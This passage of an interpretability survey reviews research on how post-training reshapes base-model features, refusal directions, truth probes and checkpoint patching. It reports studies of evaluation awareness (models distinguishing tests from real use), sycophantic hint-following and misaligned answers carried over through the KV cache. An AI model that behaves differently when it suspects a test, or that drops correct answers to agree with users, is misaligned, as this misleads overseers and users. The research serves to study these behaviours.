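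Early crosscoders found many chat-only features, but their training objective created some of them. It penalised each feature's activation multiplied by the sum of its two lengths, one for each model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and training sets each length w to minimise (a − w)² + 0.4w, where a is the concept's true strength. The best w is a − 0.2, which gives 0.8 for the chat model and exactly 0 for the base model. This effect, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, makes the concept look chat-only although the base model has it.

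The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because one shared feature incurs the same penalty as two separate ones. A crosscoder can store a concept as a single feature with length 1 in both models, or as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same direction. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two features.

To detect both faults, they calculated the multiple of each supposedly chat-only direction that best explained the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best explained the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. They applied this test to a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The older kind of crosscoder produced 3,176 features labelled chat-only, and many of these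 had ratios in the same range as shared features.

A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, with no penalty on length. The resulting crosscoder found fewer apparent chat-only features but more that passed the test. These included features for false information, for personal questions asked of the model, and for several different triggers of refusal. Some of what is new in the chat model also involves the template tokens, which separate the user's turns from the model's. New features are plausible there because little in pretraining would lead a base model to treat those markers as special.

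BatchTopK can err in the other direction, by missing real differences between models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten models, each narrowly fine-tuned, for instance on a false claim about baking cakes. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active, and the changes were small and rare, so features for them were often left out. A BatchTopK crosscoder found a feature behind the new behaviour in only four of the ten cases. A version that reserved places for differences between the models found one in all ten. As a check, the researchers compared two identical models, and no feature's length ratio differed noticeably from equality.

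In several cases, adding the recovered direction to the model from before the narrow training also produced the new behaviour, including the false belief about cakes. A direction that a crosscoder classifies as new may therefore already have an effect in the earlier model. However, most of those earlier models had already gone through instruction training, so the result does not show that the directions came from pretraining.

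### Truth and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with fully post-trained versions and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning. Truth was the feature that the later versions most clearly reused from the base models. The researchers trained truth probes on five sets of simple statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and tested them on a sixth. On activations from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the base model scored between 81% and 99%, always within 4 percentage points of probes trained on the chat model.

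The base model's truth direction also steered the chat model. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch between "true" and "false", it scored 0.66 to 0.90 across the six sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the chat model's own direction. Results were similar for Mistral-7B.

Post-training also barely changed where Llama stores facts. Du and colleagues ran each model on a false statement, replaced one activation at a time with the activation from a matching true statement, and recorded where the replacement changed the answer. The resulting maps for the base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Still, the representations were not identical, because copying activations from the base model into the chat model worked well, but copying them in the other direction often failed.

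A model's behavior can change even when the components thought to control it survive post-training. For example, chat models are often more confident than their base models, sometimes unduly so. One candidate cause was a small set of entropy neurons, units in the last layer that make the model more or less certain without changing which word it ranks first. Du and colleagues identified ten in each model and found that base and post-trained models mostly shared the same ones, with nearly the same properties. Because these neurons changed so little, the difference in confidence must have another cause, which Du and colleagues leave to future work.

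### Old features that activate in new places

Truth may be a special case, since there is little reason for chat training to change how a model represents whether Paris is in France. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) examined the full set of features learned by sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. The variance the autoencoders left unexplained rose by about 5% when a base model processed chats instead of web text, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model processed the same chats. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text rather than from post-training.

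The dictionary might transfer only because activations hardly changed. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activation had 30% to 70% of the squared error that resulted from using the base model's activation instead. Of the features active in at least one model, only 10% to 50% were active in both.

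They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and does not need to create new ones. The evidence that it changes when existing features activate is good, but the reconstruction error could also contain new features. Autoencoders can also exaggerate change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training never fell below 0.96, but after the same activations were passed through a sparse autoencoder, the similarity between their feature strengths fell as low as 0.56.

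Part of that contrast follows from arithmetic, since two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 0.28, enough to push many features over or under the autoencoder's threshold. The pattern across layers is more informative. On a task about logical inference, the feature cosine was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22, so most of the change was late in the network. Chopra also reports that safety training affected early layers more than the other tasks did, though its largest changes in feature cosine were also at layer 22.

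### How refusal can be both old and new

Base models refuse some requests before any chat training. In Du and colleagues' tests, base Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. *Base LLMs refuse too*, an online post, reports a 13% refusal rate for Pythia 12B. Chatbot transcripts in recent pretraining data might explain Llama's refusals, but they wouldn't explain Pythia's, because Pythia was trained on a text collection published in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. When the requests followed a chat model's system prompt, Pythia refused every harmful one, though often on the grounds that it was unable to help.

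Base models also have something like the chat models' refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the refusal direction from chat models and measured how far the corresponding base models' activations extended along it. In four pairs of models, the base model's activations on harmful prompts lined up with that direction.

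Du and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict this. They computed a direction from the base model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and it had very little similarity to the chat model's direction. They then added each direction to the chat model's activations while it processed harmless requests, which should make the model refuse them if the direction represents refusal.

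| Chat model | Harmless requests refused, with its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | 68% | 27% |

Both results can hold because they measure different things. Suppose that in the base model harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (1, 5) on average. The first coordinate lies along the chat model's refusal direction, and the second combines everything else that separates the two groups, such as topic and vocabulary. If individual requests vary by only about 0.2 along the first coordinate, projecting onto the refusal direction separates the groups almost perfectly, which is the kind of result Arditi and colleagues report. But the direction computed from the base model is the full difference, (1, 5), and its cosine with the refusal direction is 1/√26, or about 0.2. Moving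 the chat model's activations along it therefore produces only about a fifth of the intended shift towards refusal, and most of the movement is along the second coordinate.

The experiment by Galichin and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B is consistent with this. They chose the 64 features from the base model's dictionary that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real direction and, when added to the chat model's activations, made it refuse harmless requests about half the time. They then repeated this with the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model. This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.34 and produced refusals less than 5% of the time. Only five features were in both sets.

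All of these features came from the base model, so post-training did not have to create them, but it did have to make them respond to harmful requests. A cosine of 0.51 still leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained. The remainder might come from other base-model features, or post-training might have created it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

How later layers use a direction may also be part of the explanation. Earlier work that Du and colleagues cite found that a chat model's refusal direction can already make some base models refuse. Post-training may therefore strengthen the link between the features that respond to harm and refusal.

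In one result that doesn't fully fit the others, the base direction made the version of Llama with only supervised fine-tuning refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the full chat model. Du and colleagues suggest that later preference optimisation reduced an inner tendency to refuse. But different developers trained the two models on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that stage. The measurements may also have contributed to the gap, because the researchers took the direction from a different position in the prompt in each model.

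### Harmfulness and mistaken refusals

If a base model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model still answers most of the harmful ones, the separation can't simply reflect a decision to refuse. It might reflect harmfulness, but it might also reflect subject matter, because the harmful and harmless requests in these studies came from different datasets and differed in topic and wording.

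Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate in chat models. Llama's chat version refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so the difference in means between the two groups reflects both. Separating them takes requests where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

The answer would help diagnose mistaken refusals, such as when a chat model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. If the model's activations show refusal without harmfulness, it already distinguishes the request from harmful ones but doesn't use that distinction when deciding whether to refuse, so better examples of what to refuse should correct the mistake. If the activations also show harmfulness, the model has misjudged the request, and training on the wording of refusals is less likely to help. In Kim and Kim's experiment, better-written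 refusals were enough to correct many such mistakes, which supports the first explanation for those cases.

Several findings suggest that refusal has at least some features of its own. Kassem and colleagues recovered a feature that was most active on harmful requests paired with explicit refusals. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless general questions too, as expected if the feature represents the act of refusing. Minder and colleagues found separate features for different refusal triggers, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along four distinct directions produces four different styles of refusal.

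Developers would probably find it difficult to weaken only the trigger for mistaken refusals, because Maskey and colleagues' results show that the directions for proper and mistaken refusals overlap. This evidence makes it unlikely that a single quantity governs both harmfulness and refusal in every case, but it doesn't show that models represent harmfulness itself separately from refusal.

### Safety without a subspace of its own

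Fine-tuning a chat model for a new purpose often makes it less safe. If safety occupied its own set of directions in the weights, developers could protect those directions and train freely in the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update, and identified the directions in which it was largest. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each new update lay along those directions. The share was about the same for both, and no larger than for random directions. But keeping only the part of an update that lay along the alignment directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large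 random part, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harmful answers.

The next experiment was more realistic, in that 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the part of the update along the alignment directions made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced harmfulness no faster but reduced mathematical performance faster. The main directions of the harmful update also overlapped more with those of the mathematical update than with those of the alignment update. On this evidence, the directions that alignment changes most are ones that strongly affect the model's behaviour in general, so protecting them would hold back useful learning too.

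Ponkshe and colleagues then compared activations and found that those from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics problems. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable in these models. That conclusion is too strong for activations, because their measure compares the directions along which activations vary most. Two groups can share all of those directions but differ along one with little variance, and a probe would easily separate them.

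*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the dominant directions in a model's activations can contain little of what it needs to answer questions. Removing the ten largest directions from the activations of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from AI2, lowered its accuracy on science questions from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. The finding about weight updates is therefore better supported than the one about activations. The weight-update finding is also compatible with a single direction that controls refusal, because a direction can control refusal without containing most of what safety training changed.

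### How training changes the space as a whole

Li, Agrawal and colleagues also tracked the overall shape of the activations through training by measuring their effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If one direction holds 90% of the variance and the other nine split the rest evenly, it is about 1.7.

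During the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models, effective rank collapsed in the first steps, then grew two- to threefold as the models learned the statistics of short phrases. It then shrank again while answers to factual questions improved sharply. A small mathematical model reproduced this sequence only when some words were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than words.

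Effective rank measures how many directions a model uses. In an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model built on Llama-3.1-8B, it rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reinforcement-trained model did better than its predecessor when given 16 attempts at each mathematics problem but worse when given 256, which suggests that it had become less varied. Because effective rank does not identify the directions, a rise could come from new features or from more even use of old ones. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

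*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) examines the directions of the weight changes between base and aligned models, and its results suggest why so much of the base model survives post-training. It makes 14 comparisons across seven base models, each using the 50 directions along which a layer's incoming activations varied most. The matrices that attention uses to select which earlier positions to draw on had changed about twice as much along these directions as random changes would have. The matrices that write results back into the model's state had changed only 1.1 times as much as the random level along the directions that most affect the next word.

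This happens because a matrix's gradient is a sum of products of the activations entering it and the error signals coming back. Changes to a matrix that reads the model's state therefore follow the pattern of the activations, whatever the training objective. Ruscio and Thompson confirmed this with three short runs from one checkpoint of a small Pythia model. The ratio was 6.9 for continued pretraining, 3.5 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.7 for preference optimisation. So post-training tends to adjust how a model responds along the directions its base model already uses heavily. The tendency is modest in absolute terms, since in a model with 4,096 dimensions, twice the random level is only 2.4% of the squared size of the change.

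### Why reuse does not establish a limit

A feature's survival through post-training is much stronger evidence about what training did than about what it could have done. Gradient descent tends to make small updates, so it will reuse an existing feature that works even when learning a new one would have taken only a slightly larger update. The truth direction may have survived because nothing in post-training favoured changing it. To show that it resists change, researchers would have to try to change it and record how much data that took.

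Post-training can do more than reuse the base model's features. Some of the features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma's chat version passed a strict test for being absent from the base model at the layer they studied. Updates can also work outside the parts of the model where they usually fall. When Ruscio and Thompson restricted training to any single group of matrices, the model still adapted effectively.

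The comparisons also lack a control. Each chat model descends from one base model, so the comparisons can't show what the same post-training would have produced from a base model with different features. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also unclear. The base autoencoders worked almost as well on Qwen's chat models as on its base models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. In such a model, a feature shared by the base and chat versions may have come from the kind of text that other developers use in post-training.

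## Exchanging parts between checkpoints

Comparing features can show where a chat model differs from its base model, but not whether the difference affects its answers. To test this, researchers combine parts of two checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different stages of training. If the base model starts to answer like the chat model after receiving one of its parts, that part is enough to produce the change. If the chat model loses its new behaviour after receiving the base model's version of a part, the behaviour depended on the chat model's version.

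Model stitching exchanges whole layers. The prompt runs through the first ℓ layers of one checkpoint, and the resulting activations go straight into layer ℓ+1 of the other, which finishes the computation. Stitching unrelated networks usually requires training a joining layer that translates one network's activations into the other's, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes. Two checkpoints of the same model often don't need this layer, because the later checkpoint started from the earlier one's weights.

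Activation patching between checkpoints copies internal states from a donor to a recipient at chosen positions in the prompt. The researcher runs the donor on a prompt and saves its states after layer k, then runs the recipient on the same prompt through layer k and overwrites its states at the chosen positions with the donor's. The recipient's remaining layers then produce the answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this form, in which two models process the same input, from the more common form, in which a single model processes two different inputs.

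Suppose a prompt consists of a text followed by a question about it. Replacing the states at the text positions tests whether the checkpoints encode the text differently. Replacing the states at the question positions tests whether the checkpoints differ in what information from the text has reached those positions by that layer. Replacing the states at every position is equivalent to stitching.

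### A judgment that models often get backwards

Laubrock used both methods to study how models judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The study covered the base and post-trained versions of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen3, AI2's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the open Swiss model Apertus 1.5, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

The study used three sets of texts, each with human and AI versions on the same topics: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The students who wrote the human chat messages had never published them, so the models can't have memorised them. Laubrock can't release any of the sets because of consent, confidentiality and copyright, so other researchers can't repeat this part of the study.

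For each text, a model's score was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of the answer "human". Laubrock measured how well the scores ordered the texts with d′ ("d-prime"), the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory. The first step is to take every pair of one AI text and one human text and find the share of pairs in which the AI text has the higher score. This share is the AUC. Then

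d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

For example, suppose two AI texts score −1 and −3, and two human texts score −2 and −4. The AI text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75 and d′ is 0.95. Random scores would give a d′ of about 0, and swapping the two groups' scores would give −0.95. All four scores are negative, so the model would answer "human" every time. Signal detection theory measures this preference separately, as the criterion. A shift in the criterion moves all scores equally and can't make d′ negative. If d′ is clearly below zero, the properties that distinguish the two kinds of text are moving the scores in the wrong direction.

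Linear probes easily separated human from AI texts, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. Classifiers based only on word frequencies did at least as well, so the texts differed largely in vocabulary and style. The models made little use of these differences in their own answers. Their d′ was often near zero and sometimes well below it, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 on newspaper segments and −0.81 for the larger post-trained Gemma on chats. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the students used more of both.

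When Laubrock gave each base model and its final, post-trained version the same prompt, d′ was lower for the final version in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). The average change was similar across three wordings of the prompt (−0.29), but d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. In most conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the fall mostly reflects a change in the order of the scores behind the answers and is little evidence of a change in how many answers were right.

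Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt usually raised d′ for both base and post-trained models, but the post-trained model remained less sensitive than its base model in all five comparisons.

### Where the change occurred

To locate the change, Laubrock needed models with published checkpoints from each stage of post-training and a clear difference between those checkpoints. Only OLMo 2 and Apertus had both. In these models, d′ on the textbook summaries fell during supervised fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards, so Laubrock exchanged parts between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints. Each model has 32 layers.

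| d′ on textbook summaries | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from the base model, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 (8 lower layers) | −0.01 (16 lower layers) |
| Lower layers fine-tuned, the rest from the base model | −0.50 (8 lower layers) | −0.48 (6 lower layers) |

Each hybrid performed more like the checkpoint that supplied its lower layers, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the last steps before the answer. But some hybrids scored outside the range of the two original checkpoints. Apertus reached 0.73 when only its first layer came from the fine-tuned model. Hybrids stayed close to the expected range on a control task about simple facts, but the models did well on that task, so small disturbances were less likely to reorder the scores. The stitching results show which weights are enough to transfer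 the change, but not where the model computes it.

In patching after layer 16, exchanging the states of the text itself had almost no effect, but exchanging the states at the question and answer cue that follow it transferred the whole difference. With the second exchange, the Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42, and the fine-tuned model rose from −0.04 to 0.41. The two methods suggest that fine-tuning changed early-layer weights in a way that affected what information from the text reached the question positions.

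Fine-tuning also changed the encoding of the text in one of the two models. Copying the fine-tuned model's text states into the base model carried over 22% to 46% of the difference in the lower layers of Apertus, but none at any layer tested in OLMo 2. The lack of an effect at layer 16 is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then the question positions have used the recipient's own encoding of the text from earlier layers.

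Probes gave similar results. At the text positions, a probe trained on one checkpoint worked nearly as well on the other. At the last position, where the answer forms, the d′ of these transferred probes fell by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. In four of the six models, on at least one set of texts, even newly trained probes performed worse at that position after post-training. Post-training had therefore made some of the information harder to read there. Laubrock considers the results partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which post-training mainly selects how a model uses what it learned in pretraining.

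### Negated statements

Laubrock repeated the study with public data so that others could check it, and this time post-training improved the answers. The models judged 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on all six base models reached the maximum possible d′ of 4.54. The answers of two base models scored far lower, at 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, and both models answered "False" to almost every statement. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2's answers scored 3.36 and Apertus's scored 4.54.

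Both Gemma models also improved, although their base versions gave little probability to either "True" or "False", which makes their scores less reliable. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly, so post-training could not improve their scores. It slightly lowered OLMo 3's score, to 3.80.

Laubrock trained a second probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones, where it scored −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. Its direction represented whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the negation, which may explain the earlier failure. After fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way scored 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. Laubrock did not check whether the base models' answers varied with this direction from statement to statement.

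In all four models that Laubrock traced, the states after the statement carried the repair by the middle of the network. The models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, replacing only the states of the statement's own words after layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair to the base model. Replacing these states transferred at most 45% in the larger Gemma, 23% in Apertus and 19% in the smaller Gemma.

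The result for OLMo 2 was much the same (75%) when the statement came before the question, so that the model processed the statement without yet having the question. Fine-tuning had thus changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding without further training. This is direct evidence that post-training can change a representation as well as how it is used, and it counts against any account in which pretraining fixes representations permanently.

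The fine-tuning data may be one reason why negation improved and authorship did not. Among the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. The search relied on fixed text patterns, so it could have missed requests worded differently.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong rule

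To test the effect of the data directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in all but one condition, added about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. The judgments had correct authorship labels in one condition and random labels in another. In a third, the more formal texts were labeled AI regardless of who had written them, and in a fourth, the judgments were about the text's topic rather than its authorship. The table gives the average d′ of three runs per condition.

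| Added judgments | Unseen news | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Topic of the text | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text, including textbook summaries, a different genre from the training texts. On the chats, the same training reversed the answers, because properties that indicate AI writing in news tend to indicate human writing in these chats. Even in the base model, a probe trained on news scored −0.44 on the chats.

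The fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with this news probe, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. A classifier that used only the words of the news texts also ordered the chats backwards, but its correlation with the model's answers was only 0.32. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected the answer to a feature that the base model already used to represent news.

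The model still had the information it needed to judge the chats after fine-tuning. A probe trained on the chats scored 1.32, close to the base model's 1.42. But the training examples didn't require the model to use that information, since the feature for news fitted every label. Correct labels can therefore teach a rule that holds only in the setting they came from, and a test on new examples from that setting won't show that the rule fails elsewhere. To exclude such a rule, a developer would need labelled examples from a setting where it fails, such as the chats.

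This is good evidence that a base model's features can determine how training on ambiguous examples generalises, as the default version of the thesis holds. But the evidence is incomplete because every run started from the same base model. The study also does not explain the decline that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. The run without added judgments used only 2% of the official conversations and a lighter form of fine-tuning, and it did not reproduce that decline.

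### Exchanges that move other behaviours

At every layer, a model's key-value cache stores the information that later positions need from earlier ones. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) exchanged this cache between models before and after narrow fine-tuning on 12 tasks. For instance, the fine-tuned model could process a prompt, and the original model could then write the answer using the fine-tuned model's cache.

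Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the cache, as did harmful tendencies. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, one Qwen model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer.

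Much of the effect came from a few positions, including tokens of the system prompt and the chat template, which were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may act like steering, by activating behaviour that the original model can already produce. This result is only weak evidence about pretraining on its own, because the original models had already been instruction-trained. The fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on their own cache with full fine-tuning or a higher learning rate.

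Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." This tendency usually grew during the final reinforcement learning stage. In two models, they took the checkpoints from before and after that stage and swapped the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on the others) of six middle layers. The swap moved the effect of such hints 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In one model, some of the first control swaps, which used random layers, had similar effects, apparently because they included a layer that also matters for hints. New controls that avoided this layer had little effect.

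The attention heads responsible for following hints already existed in the base models. Most base models followed hints in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. It then followed hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Ordinary assistant training had activated an unwanted mechanism from pretraining, which is a clear case of spillover. This finding applies mainly to multiple-choice questions, since these heads contributed only modestly to free-form answers.

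*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found the relevant heads in both kinds of model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late ones were the same before and after instruction tuning. The strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect after tuning, so tuning appears to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

Which layers matter depends on the behaviour being measured. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) compared the next-word prediction at each layer with the model's final prediction and found that instruction-tuned models converge on the final prediction in later layers than base models do. Exchanging the late feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, affected this delay far more than exchanging early or middle ones. When a Gemma chat model received the base model's late blocks, blind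 judging favoured the intact model in 94.7% of comparisons on assistant-style prompts, but accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%. Late layers may therefore matter more for how an assistant writes, while Laubrock's results suggest that earlier layers matter more for how a model interprets a task.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an exchange that failed in an exploratory test on 15 pairs of arithmetic problems. Inserting states from one post-training checkpoint into another should have changed the digit that the second checkpoint carried, but the hybrid never produced the complete answer expected from a successful exchange. The checkpoints may still contain the information, because the computation may be spread over more positions or layers than the exchange covered.

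### Evaluation awareness from stage to stage

Published checkpoints also let researchers follow a single distinction through training, such as the one between a test and ordinary use. A model's ability to make this distinction is called evaluation awareness. It matters for safety because a model that behaves better when tested can make the test results misleading.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a direction for this distinction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluation. In the base models of both the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, this direction already separated test questions from real users' chats. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. The directions after fine-tuning had cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 with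 those of the two base models, and the directions at all later stages were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Test questions and real chats also differ in topic, style and length, which may account for some of the separation.

The rate at which models mention that they may be in a test is less stable. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave 444 safety prompts, mostly harmful requests, to checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model and searched their written reasoning for such remarks. The remarks appeared in about 1.2% of cases at the end of pretraining. The rate rose during supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply after preference optimisation and rose again during reinforcement learning.

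The training data probably explain much of the first rise. The supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation sets shared 6,735 prompts. On these prompts, 21% of the fine-tuning answers contained such remarks, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in the preference set. The base model could already distinguish tests from ordinary use to some extent, but the model seems to have learned to comment on the difference largely from post-training examples.

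Heidari and colleagues did not find the drop after preference optimisation. They used questions from an honesty test and judged whole answers, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. Steering with their direction made models mention tests more often, but the correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and the model's remarks about testing was below 0.19 in every model. A model not mentioning that it is being tested is therefore poor evidence that its activations don't represent the test.

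## How little training is enough

Swapping parts between checkpoints shows where post-training acts. Researchers can also test how little post-training a base model needs. They reason that a model that needs very little must have learned most of what it uses during pretraining.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave this idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and it learns only which "subdistribution of formats" to use when replying to people from alignment. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, most of them from online forums. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in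 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

The model was less good at recognising which requests to refuse. After training on a set that included 13 examples of refusing toxic or malicious requests, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a handful of examples can teach a model to refuse without teaching it to recognise every request it should refuse.

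Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got similar results without changing any weights. They put a description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before each question they gave a base model. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, while its official chat version averaged 4.44. The Llama-2-7B base model averaged 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues accepted that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still require fine-tuning.

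They also had chat models write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. For Llama 2, the base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were often stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and safety disclaimers.

These percentages are weak evidence about selectivity. The base model received the chat model's text up to each position, so once an answer had begun with an apology, the base model only had to continue a refusal. For a request about killing a Python process, the important choice is whether to begin with the apology, and that choice may take up one token in a hundred.

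### More data keeps helping on reasoning tasks

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) raised the main objection in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Scores kept rising roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6.

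They also compared two sets of 1,000 training examples on Llama-3-8B. After training on the *LIMA* examples, the model solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. After training on worked GSM8K solutions, it solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the first model's answers to these problems in 84.4% of comparisons and the second model's in 0.24%. Preference judgments like those behind the original hypothesis can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

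When GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type, formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But their results don't cleanly separate style from reasoning. Across four versions of Llama-3-8B, the total number of mathematical mistakes correlated almost as well with formatting errors (r² of 0.93) as with reasoning errors (0.98). They also acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught the models to apply reasoning they already had, which a defender of the hypothesis could accept.

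### Measuring a task by its shortest program

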